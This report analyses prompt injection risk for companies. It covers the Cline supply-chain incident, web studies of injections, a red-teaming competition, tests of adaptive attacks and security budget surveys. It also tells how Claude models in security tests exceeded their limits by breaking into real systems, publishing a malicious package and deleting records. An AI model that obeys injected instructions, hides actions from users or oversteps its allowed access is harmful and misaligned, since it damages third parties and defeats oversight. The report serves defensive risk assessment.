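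The job had few permissions of its own, but it shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant files there, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal Cline's credentials for publishing software. The flaw involved excessive agency as well as prompt injection, since a bot that sorts bug reports has no obvious need to run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan disclosed it publicly on February 9, and then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On February 17 someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without users'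 permission.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a security blog's count of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower because automated systems can download a package repeatedly. Cline withdrew the compromised version after about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected, which spared most of its users. Cline calls the added software "benign," and most victims probably lost only the time they spent removing it. An attacker who wanted passwords could have used the same access to do far more damage.

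The blog that LWN quotes states as fact that the attacker stole the token through prompt injection. Good circumstantial evidence supports this. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the attack, lists test reports that a suspected attacker had filed by January 31, more than a week before Khan went public. They came from an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation. Khan, whom the AI Incident Database quotes, says the proof-of-concept tests ran on a copy of Cline's project. The timeline shows opportunity and apparent preparation, but that is weaker evidence than a log of the theft.

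The public record of the incident omits almost all of this. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the release to a compromised token, as does Cline's short summary on its blog. Both are accurate, but anyone relying on them would classify the incident as a supply-chain compromise.

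Cline is better evidence of likelihood than EchoLeak because someone exploited the flaw. The altered package appeared eight days after Khan's disclosure, and the first probing probably came earlier. A company that lets a model read public submissions and run commands should expect attackers to discover this setup within weeks. One case isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate, though, and Cline is a popular open-source project, which is easier to inspect and more attractive to attack than one company's internal assistant.

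Injection attempts come from legitimate companies as well as criminals. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending prompts that asked visiting AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. The admission confirms that agents received such requests during ordinary work, but not that any agent handed over data or that anyone suffered a loss.

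### What OWASP's round-ups add

OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups of exploits involving AI. According to Claw Times, a small news site, the edition for January 1 to April 11, 2026 lists eight cases, and Cline isn't among them. Only one of the eight, GrafanaGhost, is labeled as indirect prompt injection, and it was a way to extract data from Grafana's AI features rather than a confirmed theft.

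Several of the other cases did involve real harm. Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The data supplier Mercor suffered a breach linked to compromised versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to models, and Meta paused its work with Mercor. Losing a customer like Meta, even temporarily, could cost a supplier more than the technical cleanup.

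These numbers can't be turned into a rate because OWASP selects the cases and doesn't try to be exhaustive. OWASP (2025) says its lists include both documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities, and the two are easy to confuse. Claw Times writes that someone exploited Google's Vertex AI platform, while SC Media describes the same case as a scenario that researchers uncovered.

Claw Times reports that OWASP filed the Mexican breach partly under excessive agency, but the attackers were using AI as a tool, so giving the agencies' own AI agents fewer permissions would not have stopped them. If the data behind the 2026 Top 10 includes similar cases under that label, the evidence for ranking excessive agency third is somewhat weaker than it looks. SC Media's broader summary is more reliable: attackers are exploiting identities, excessive permissions and suppliers more than flaws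 in the models themselves. IBM's interviews also support this.

### When a model causes harm without an injection

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had made a configuration mistake that left the connection open.

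Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that most concerns Anthropic. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abort its task.

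In these tests, the models were pursuing the goal the testers had given them, with access the testers didn't know they had. No attacker had planted instructions. The tests closely fit OWASP's definition of excessive agency, because the task needed a connection to only one practice network and the models could reach the whole internet. The models also worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, and their instructions never specified which systems were off limits.

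Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that containment failed both in the incidents disclosed in July and in an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar adds that ordinary security practice would have prevented the damage in both cases. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have stopped its four incidents, but argues that Claude should behave well even when isolation fails.

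McKerchar's lesson is more useful to a company that buys a model, because the buyer can restrict a network connection but can't retrain Claude. But a business agent that books travel or buys supplies needs the internet, so the company also has to limit what the agent may do there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

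The tests differ from office work because the testers had asked the models to carry out a cyberattack, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But a similar mistake could easily happen in a company, because telling an agent that it is in a test environment doesn't limit what it can reach. For example, an engineer might tell an agent that it is working on a copy of the billing system when it is actually connected to the live one. The agent could then delete customers' invoices while treating the work as harmless practice.

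Unlike most accounts of AI incidents, Anthropic's includes a count of the runs in which nothing similar happened. Anthropic's first report, from July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents it disclosed involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, however, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The two sets of figures are compatible because the first includes many runs in which the model had no open connection or no reason to use one. A risk register needs both parts:

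chance of harm per run = chance that the boundary fails × chance that the model then does harm

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an agent 10,000 times a year, its access controls fail in one run in 1,000, and the agent does harm in 30 percent of those failures. The company should expect three incidents a year. Switching from a model that does harm in 80 percent of failures to one that does harm in 30 percent cuts the expected number from eight to three. Reducing control failures to one in 100,000 runs cuts it from three to 0.03.

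The 30 percent figure is far too high for an agent that files expense reports, because it comes from a simulation built to provoke the behavior. A company can get a better estimate by leaving a decoy password where the agent can find it but has no reason to use it, and counting how often the agent tries to log in with it.

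## What security research shows about prompt injection

The disclosed exploits prove that prompt injection can work, but they don't show how often people attempt it or how often attempts succeed. Researchers study these questions separately. Some search public websites for instructions aimed at AI systems, which gives a rough idea of how often people try. Others attack models themselves and count the successes. The searches published in 2026 found thousands of pranks and protests but very few attempts at theft. In the tests, attackers tricked every model, though they rarely succeeded against the best models.

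### How often people try

In April 2026, Google described a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google used software to find pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and had people check the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches came from articles about prompt injection.

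Most of the genuine injections were fairly harmless. Site owners told visiting AI assistants to tweet like a bird, recommend their business over others, add context to a summary or go away. A few were more harmful. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions prompts telling an AI to collect credentials and email them to an attacker, and others tried to delete the user's files. Google thinks these mostly came from individual site owners running experiments or pranks. It did not find attackers making much use of the data theft techniques researchers published in 2025.

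Google found that malicious injections rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, and news reports repeated the figure. Google did not publish the counts behind it. A rise from 50 injections to 66 would give the same percentage as a rise from 5,000 to 6,600, but the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give counts. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Some of these injections had more than one purpose:

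| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding the AI's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a business, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Fewer than one injection in a thousand tried to steal data. In the Common Crawl sample, the sites' own operators wrote about 81 percent of the injections, and many of these operators apparently didn't want AI tools reading their pages. A company whose assistant browses the web should therefore expect nuisance injections more often than attempted data theft. For example, a purchasing assistant that compares suppliers might return gibberish, or recommend a supplier whose website contains hidden text asking for praise.

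Both searches start from lists of known phrases (3,963 in Khodayari and colleagues' case), so they find crude injections but tend to miss clever ones. This partly explains the low sophistication that Google reports. An attacker who wants a particular company's data also has little reason to post instructions on a public page. The EchoLeak researchers used an email, and the flaw in Cline involved bug reports. Common Crawl doesn't include email inboxes or most social media.

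*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, gives a more alarming account. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells defenses against these attacks. It describes a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, and 12 other cases from its own monitoring. Data destruction was the aim of 14.2 percent of the injections it detected, whereas only about 1 percent of those in Khodayari and colleagues' sample contained destructive or similar commands. A higher share is expected because Unit 42 looks for malicious sites. It also rates severity by the writer's intent, so a hidden instruction on a small website for an AI to delete its database counts as critical whether or not any agent that reads it has a database.

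Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the advertising trick worked on a reviewer in real use. But the scam page is good evidence that some criminals are trying, because the seller stood to make money. The security company Forcepoint found similar cases, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can make payments, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It also found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some of the writers share tools.

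These studies help assess whether OWASP's defense effect explains why incident records contain so few injections. Defenses can make an injection fail, but they don't remove it from a public web page, so they can't directly explain why only 13 of 15,387 injections were attempts to steal data. Low interest among attackers explains that better, though good defenses may have discouraged some of them. Google's explanation is that attackers used to find injection exotic and difficult, and that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even when an injection worked. It expects both obstacles to shrink as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

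Khodayari and colleagues also tested how well the injections they found would work. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarized web pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. A company that builds a browsing assistant can choose such a format at little cost.

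### What skilled attackers achieved

People who design attacks for a prize do better than people who paste a line into a website. In 2025 Zou and colleagues reported on a large public competition to attack agents that use tools. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe its successor, which covered more kinds of agent and set a harder task. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

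The company Gray Swan ran the competition with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It built 41 scenarios in which an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In one, the participant had to get an assistant checking for urgent mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The agent's final answer usually also had to hide what had happened from the user.

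Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2 percent of attempts. Attacks worked at least sometimes against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using business tools were the easiest to trick, at 4.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for those operating a screen and 2.5 percent for those writing code. More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability, as Zou and colleagues had also found.

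The headline rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could experiment freely and submit only their better attacks for judging. Among the 67,634 submissions, the overall success rate is about 12.8 percent, four times the rate across all attempts. The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the headline rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the rules on hiding it in roughly half of those cases. For a company whose agent can make payments, the 16 percent figure is more relevant, because noticing a fraudulent transfer afterward may not bring the money back.

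In other ways, the competition made attacks easier. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger emailing a company's assistant knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single-step attack, and say the rates don't measure how often attacks happen. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. One model they tested both ways, Kimi K2, resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning on.

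Staff at several of the competing developers helped write the paper and have a stake in the results. Gray Swan reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names from participants, so nobody could single out a rival's model.

The most worrying result is that attackers can often reuse a successful attack on other models. Gray Swan tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Picking a robust model thus gives a company good protection against attacks copied from weaker ones, but an attacker who beats the robust model may have an attack that works on many other models.

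Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Reflection model. Gray Swan is also running a three-week contest that targets complete commercial agents, including the software around the model. Reflection, which co-sponsors the contest, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Its results should be more useful to buyers because companies deploy complete agents.

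### Defenses against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defense on a fixed collection of known attacks. This makes the defense look better than it is, especially if they designed it with similar attacks in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses by letting automated and human attackers see how each defense responded and keep changing their approach. The attackers beat most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

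Attacks got past every type of defense. Prompts worded to tell the model which text to trust let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones. Three of the four injection detectors failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time. Another defense relied on a hidden check. Attackers beat it 76 percent of the time without knowing about the check and 95 percent of the time when they knew. More than 500 people also tried to beat the defenses. On a selected set of cases where automated attacks succeeded 69 percent of the time, the human participants together succeeded in every case.

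Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defense could fail, not how much effort it would take to beat. Most criminals would give up sooner or try something easier. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer of defense because these stop some unsophisticated attacks, and the web studies suggest that most attempts are unsophisticated. But a vendor's claim that its filter stops 99 percent of attacks means little unless the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks to the filter.

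Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, shows how far results can diverge. Its developers reported that 2 percent of attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues got 96 percent. In Gray Swan's competition, a version of SecAlign came in below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5 percent. These figures can all be correct, because they count different things:

| Test | What the rate counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
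| Khodayari and colleagues | Trials in which a model obeyed an injection found on the web | 0.2% to 8% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Single attempts by participants | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, reuse | Attacks that had already worked on at least one model | 2.5% to 53% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Cases in which an adaptive attacker eventually succeeded | 71% to 100% |

A CISO who sees a success rate in a product brochure should first find out which of these it resembles.

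### Scores for newer models

The models in these tests date from 2025, and developers have improved on them since. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital consultancy, Anthropic's June 2026 card lists a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive injection attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The same month, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the sister model of Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In Anthropic's wider tests of attacks on agents, however, Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to two earlier models.

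An injection score goes out of date faster than most companies renew a software contract. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5, released in July, "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from November, five months after the card that reported the 0.41 percent figure.

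OpenAI's results show why buyers should ask how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when testers typed an attack into the chat, but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content. The second result matters more to a company because outside content includes email from strangers. OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Similarly, an injection test in which every attack fails doesn't establish that a model will resist injection in all settings.

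Google's models have improved from a weaker starting point. SecurityWeek reports that one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5. When Gray Swan reused its successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. Google has since replaced all of these models, but it writes that injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

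Comparing developers is harder than following one developer's progress. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed attack success rates on the LivePI benchmark of 10.7 percent against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Opus 4.6 rate is about twenty times the 0.5 percent recorded for the older Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition, most likely because LivePI is a different test. The order of the models within one benchmark is more informative than the percentages, and the scores developers report for their own models are not a sound basis for comparing them.

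Developers also differ in how much they disclose about prompt injection. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one published attack success rates across a range of 1 to 200 attempts, with safeguards on and off. Those details matter because attackers rarely stop after one failure.

### One hundred tries at 1 percent

Suppose that each try at tricking an assistant has a 1 percent chance of success and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

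1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

If each try has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. At 0.1 percent per try, the chance is still about 10 percent. Willison argues on similar grounds that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is "effectively worthless," since an attacker needs only one to get through. That is about right for a company facing a determined attacker, but too strong for one that sees a few clumsy attempts a year, since the filter will stop most of them.

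The same arithmetic matters when reading a system card. If Fable 5's 0.41 percent were the chance that a single try succeeds, the chance that at least one of 200 independent tries succeeds would be 56 percent. If it were the share of tasks on which any of 200 tries succeeded, it would already account for repeated tries, and the model would be far safer.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. In Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, participants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scored scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, the probability of beating the model in any given scenario would have been 1 − 0.995^324, or about 80 percent. Participants would then have beaten it in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Participants didn't spread their efforts evenly, which explains part of the gap, but the model also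 seems to have been much harder to trick in some scenarios than in others.

The average rate may not match any company's actual risk. If all the successes fall in 13 of 37 equally popular scenarios, the rate there is about 1.4 percent, and 100 tries have a 76 percent chance of at least one success. In the other 24 scenarios, 100 tries would probably all fail. A company can't tell from the published average which group its mail assistant belongs to, but it can learn more by having someone attack the assistant.

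Attackers also learn from failed attempts. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent when attackers could continue over several turns of conversation. Those attacks were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to trick the model. Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually can't see why it failed, so they learn more slowly. The company may also notice a run of strange emails and block the sender. Participants in Gray Swan's competition got immediate feedback and weren't blocked.

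Successful attacks are also correlated across companies, because a flaw like EchoLeak exposes every customer of the same assistant at once. A long period with few losses, followed by many at the same time, is more plausible than a steady rate of loss.

### From a success rate to a loss

Even a perfectly measured success rate is only one factor in a company's expected annual loss. For a single serious attack, a rough formula is:

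expected annual loss = chance of a serious attacker × chance that at least one try works × chance that the assistant can reach valuable data and send it out × chance that nobody stops it in time × cost

Take the mail assistant whose compromise would cost $2 million. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance per year that a serious attacker makes 100 tries, each with a 1 percent chance of success. Suppose also that valuable data is within reach half the time and that the company fails to stop the theft 80 percent of the time. The expected annual loss is about $10,000. All of these inputs are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter:

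| Change | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| The chance of a serious attacker rises from 2% to 20% | $101,000 |
| The success rate per try falls from 1% to 0.1% | $1,500 |
| The assistant loses every way of sending data out | $0 |

Switching to a model that is ten times harder to trick cuts the loss by 85 percent, rather than 90 percent, because the attacker still gets 100 tries. That is a large gain for what may be a small change in price, but a tenfold rise in attackers' interest, which the company can't control, would more than cancel it. The company can also limit what the assistant can reach. This removes the theft whatever the other numbers are, but it doesn't remove other losses and may make the assistant less useful.

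Companies probably overestimate the chance that somebody notices an injection more than any other factor. Many assume that an employee will see something odd in the assistant's answer. In Gray Swan's competition, an attack usually counted only if the answer showed no sign of it, and participants still managed this thousands of times. The log of the agent's actions often contains evidence of the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice. A company that relies on its staff to spot injections should set the chance that one goes unnoticed close to 100 percent.

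### How seriously to take the tests

Skeptics have good reasons to discount the tests. Testers gave attackers information that outsiders lack, free and unlimited tries, and scenarios in which a harmful action was always possible. The models were also older than those now on sale. Among the injections people have actually put on the web, 54 templates account for 95 percent of cases. These injections seldom target anything valuable and seldom work. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need prompt injection, so it makes more sense for a company to give its staff a second login factor before it buys an injection filter.

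The argument for treating the tests as a warning is that attackers succeeded with small rewards and limited time. Gray Swan's prize pool comes to less than $5 per successful attack. A criminal who could empty a company's mailboxes could gain much more, and could spend longer than a few weeks trying. Some of the rules also limited attackers to one piece of text, in one place, with one chance to affect the agent's behavior. Most companies seem to be protected at the moment because few capable attackers are trying, and that could change much faster than a company can redesign the agents it depends on.

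The first argument is stronger for estimating this year's losses. The tests don't justify a high likelihood in the risk register, and the web studies are a modest reason to choose a low one. The second is stronger for deciding how to build a system, because the tests reliably show that an agent will sometimes follow instructions from an outsider. An assistant that can only summarize public web pages needs little additional protection. An agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds needs a limit on the size of those refunds before deployment, even if the company has never seen an attack.

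## Security budgets: how much goes to AI, and how the sum is justified

*AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 69 percent of 500 US security executives surveyed wanted to put new money into AI, more than chose anything else, though 55 percent had flat or shrinking budgets. The surveys are less clear about what the AI money buys, because some combine spending on securing AI systems with spending on AI tools for security, and none isolates spending on prompt injection.

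### What five surveys count as AI spending

Muncaster's figures come from an annual benchmark by IANS, a research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) draws on a survey that the consulting firm ran with GLG, which connects clients with paid experts. Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026) has by far the largest sample. Thales, which sells encryption and other data security products, commissioned the research firm 451 Research to run the survey online. ETR (2026), a market research firm, surveyed members of its own community of technology leaders. *From Adoption to Accountability*, from the security operations software vendor Exabeam, covers companies with at least 500 employees.

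| Survey | Who answered | Main figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS, 2026 | About 500 US security executives | 69% name AI as a priority for new money | Unclear, probably both kinds |
| BCG and GLG | 302 security leaders, March 2026 | Security spending grew 12% in 2025 | All security spending |
| Thales | 3,120 security and IT professionals in 20 countries | 30% have a dedicated AI security budget, up from 20% | Security for AI |
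| ETR | 517 security-focused technology leaders | 59% plan to spend more on LLM and generative AI protection | Security for AI |
| Exabeam | 750 IT decision-makers in 12 countries, December 2025 | 44% say AI is driving budget changes | AI for security |

Thales separates the two kinds most clearly because it lists "Security for AI" as its own spending area. A quarter of respondents ranked it in their top three, second only to cloud security at 33 percent. Identity and access management, which controls who can log in to what, came third overall, but more respondents ranked it first (300, against 227 for security for AI).

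The rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of companies with a dedicated AI security budget is harder to interpret, because it reflects how companies keep their accounts and doesn't measure how much they spend. One company might have a dedicated budget of $20,000 while another spends $2 million on the same risks from its general security budget. In Thales' survey, 53 percent of respondents still paid for AI security out of existing security budgets.

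ETR also asked about protecting AI. More companies now plan to increase spending on LLM and generative AI protection than on any other security area, including cloud security, which had led for two years according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But a company that goes from $10,000 to $20,000 counts as much in that ranking as one that adds $1 million. ETR's release calls LLM protection the "top cybersecurity budget priority," but also says that identity security remains the highest-priority category overall.

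Exabeam's 44 percent refers to "adoption of AI and automation in security operations," such as software that sorts alerts. Wider use of AI across the business, which 32 percent chose, is closer to security for AI, since a company that uses more AI has more to protect. Respondents could choose up to three drivers, so some may be counted in both shares.

AI platforms are also what 44 percent of Exabeam's respondents would cut first if they had to reduce spending by 10 percent. Exabeam presents the two figures as a tension, but they may come from different people. One person could also sensibly give both answers, because a company can cancel last year's trial of an AI tool more easily than it can remove the firewall that everything else depends on.

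Press accounts differ on what the IANS figure of 69 percent means. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, writes that 69 percent of CISOs made "AI for security" their main priority. Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, writes only "AI" and notes that respondents could pick several priorities. They must have been able to, because Muncaster gives 51 percent for automating security operations and 39 percent for identity improvements, which brings the total to 159 percent. Nick Kakolowski of IANS talks about using interest in AI to fund "security initiatives that enable AI use," which sounds more like security for AI. The 69 percent probably combines AI for security with security for AI.

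BCG's slides distinguish security for AI, AI for security and AI-enabled threats, but their list of product categories has no entry for AI. A tool that stops employees from pasting customer records into a chatbot would presumably fall under data security, and a control on a cloud-hosted model under cloud security. More than half of respondents expected to spend more in each of those two categories, but there is no way to tell how much of the increase would be for AI.

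EY's *Cybersecurity leaders investing in AI and agentic defenses* (2026) clearly covers AI for security. It surveyed 500 leaders at US companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Only 9 percent of their organizations devoted a quarter or more of the security budget to AI tools for cybersecurity, but 48 percent expected to do so within two years. If they are right, the average share will be at least 12 percent by then. With total budgets growing slowly, companies could reach that share only by making deep cuts elsewhere or by relabeling what they already buy. Relabeling seems likely because BCG reports that established vendors are asking customers to pay more for AI-enabled features, so renewing an old email filter may count as buying an AI product.

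None of these surveys gives a figure for spending on prompt injection defenses. BCG asked whether companies use prompt injection detection, but not what they pay for it. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey of 201 CISOs that the retail and hospitality industry's information-sharing group ran with IANS, asked about concerns. Of those surveyed, 74 percent were concerned about leakage through public AI tools and 29 percent about "model poisoning or prompt injection." ETR's LLM protection category comes closest to a spending figure, but much of that money may be meant to prevent leakage. ETR's respondents named keeping sensitive data out of prompts as their hardest data protection problem twice as often as any other.

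### How much money the AI line amounts to

IANS gave AI its own spending category for the first time in 2026. According to Hinton, AI accounts for 3 percent of the average security budget, compared with 37 percent for staff and 35 percent for all software, including AI. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) puts typical security budgets at about $1 million for companies with revenue of up to $100 million, and at more than $30 million for those above $10 billion. If both groups spend 3 percent of their security budgets on AI, that is about $30,000 a year for a typical company in the first group and more than $900,000 for one in the second.

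These sums probably leave out a lot of spending. Only 24 percent of organizations in the IANS survey track AI separately within the security budget. Another 38 percent mix it in with other security spending, and the remaining 38 percent pay for it from IT, data or innovation budgets. Work on permissions may appear in budgets as staff time or identity software.

Companies that track AI separately are also more likely to have increased its funding. About 70 percent of them did, compared with 42 percent of those that mix it in and 31 percent of those that pay from other departments' budgets. Weighted by the size of each group, the overall share is:

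0.24 × 70% + 0.38 × 42% + 0.38 × 31% ≈ 45%

Sixty-nine percent of executives named AI as a priority for new money, but only about 45 percent of organizations increased AI funding. A CISO shouldn't conclude that creating a budget line will bring in money. Hinton points out that the figures don't establish cause and effect, and a company may well create the line only once the bills are large enough to notice.

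Some of the increase comes at the expense of other security work. Nearly 90 percent of RH-ISAC's CISOs expected to invest more in AI-related security over the next 12 to 18 months. Asked how this affected their total budget, 42 percent reported no meaningful impact, 28 percent said they were moving existing funds, and about 27 percent reported an increase. Whether moving funds makes a company safer depends on what gets cut or delayed. Canceling a duplicate monitoring tool to pay for agent monitoring probably makes sense, but postponing patches probably doesn't, because software flaws are the most common way attackers get in, according to Verizon's breach data.

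### Why IANS and BCG disagree about growth

For 2025, IANS reports that security budgets grew by 4 percent on average, while BCG reports that security spending grew by 12 percent. A CISO could therefore present a 10 percent increase as generous or modest, depending on which figure they cite.

The IANS figure comes from IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), which surveyed 587 security executives between April and August 2025, 88 percent of them in the United States. BCG calls its survey global, but slower budget growth in the United States is unlikely to fully explain the difference. In Exabeam's survey, 84 percent of US respondents expected increases of at least 10 percent in 2026, while in IANS's survey of US executives for that year, only 45 percent had any increase. And ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), which covers 201 decision-makers at mostly multinational companies,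 found average growth of 5 percent in 2026.

Company size doesn't explain the gap either. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) covers 355 CISOs at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and their security budgets grew by 5 percent in 2025.

Some headlines about IANS conflict because of the difference between a mean and a median. In 2026 the mean budget increase was 5 percent because a minority of companies had large increases, but the median was zero. IANS's 4 percent for 2025 is already a mean, however, so using the median instead would probably widen the gap with BCG.

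A better explanation is that BCG's sample contains many more companies with growing budgets. More than 80 percent of its respondents expected to keep increasing their budgets into 2027, whereas 47 percent of IANS's had an increase in 2025. The IANS figures for 2026 show how much this matters. If 45 percent of companies had increases and the average across all companies was 5 percent, then the average increase among the growing companies was at least:

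5% / 0.45 ≈ 11%

That is close to BCG's figure. Ownership could explain such a difference between samples, since Hinton reports average growth of 14 percent at companies backed by venture capital, 10 percent at those backed by private equity and 1 percent at government and nonprofit organizations. This is a guess, because BCG's slides don't break down its sample by ownership.

The questions differed too. IANS asked about the security budget, while BCG asked about the company's cybersecurity spending. If the data department pays for a tool to monitor its AI agents, only BCG's question clearly includes that cost. IANS also asked in mid-2025, before any emergency spending that autumn, while BCG asked in March 2026, after the year had ended.

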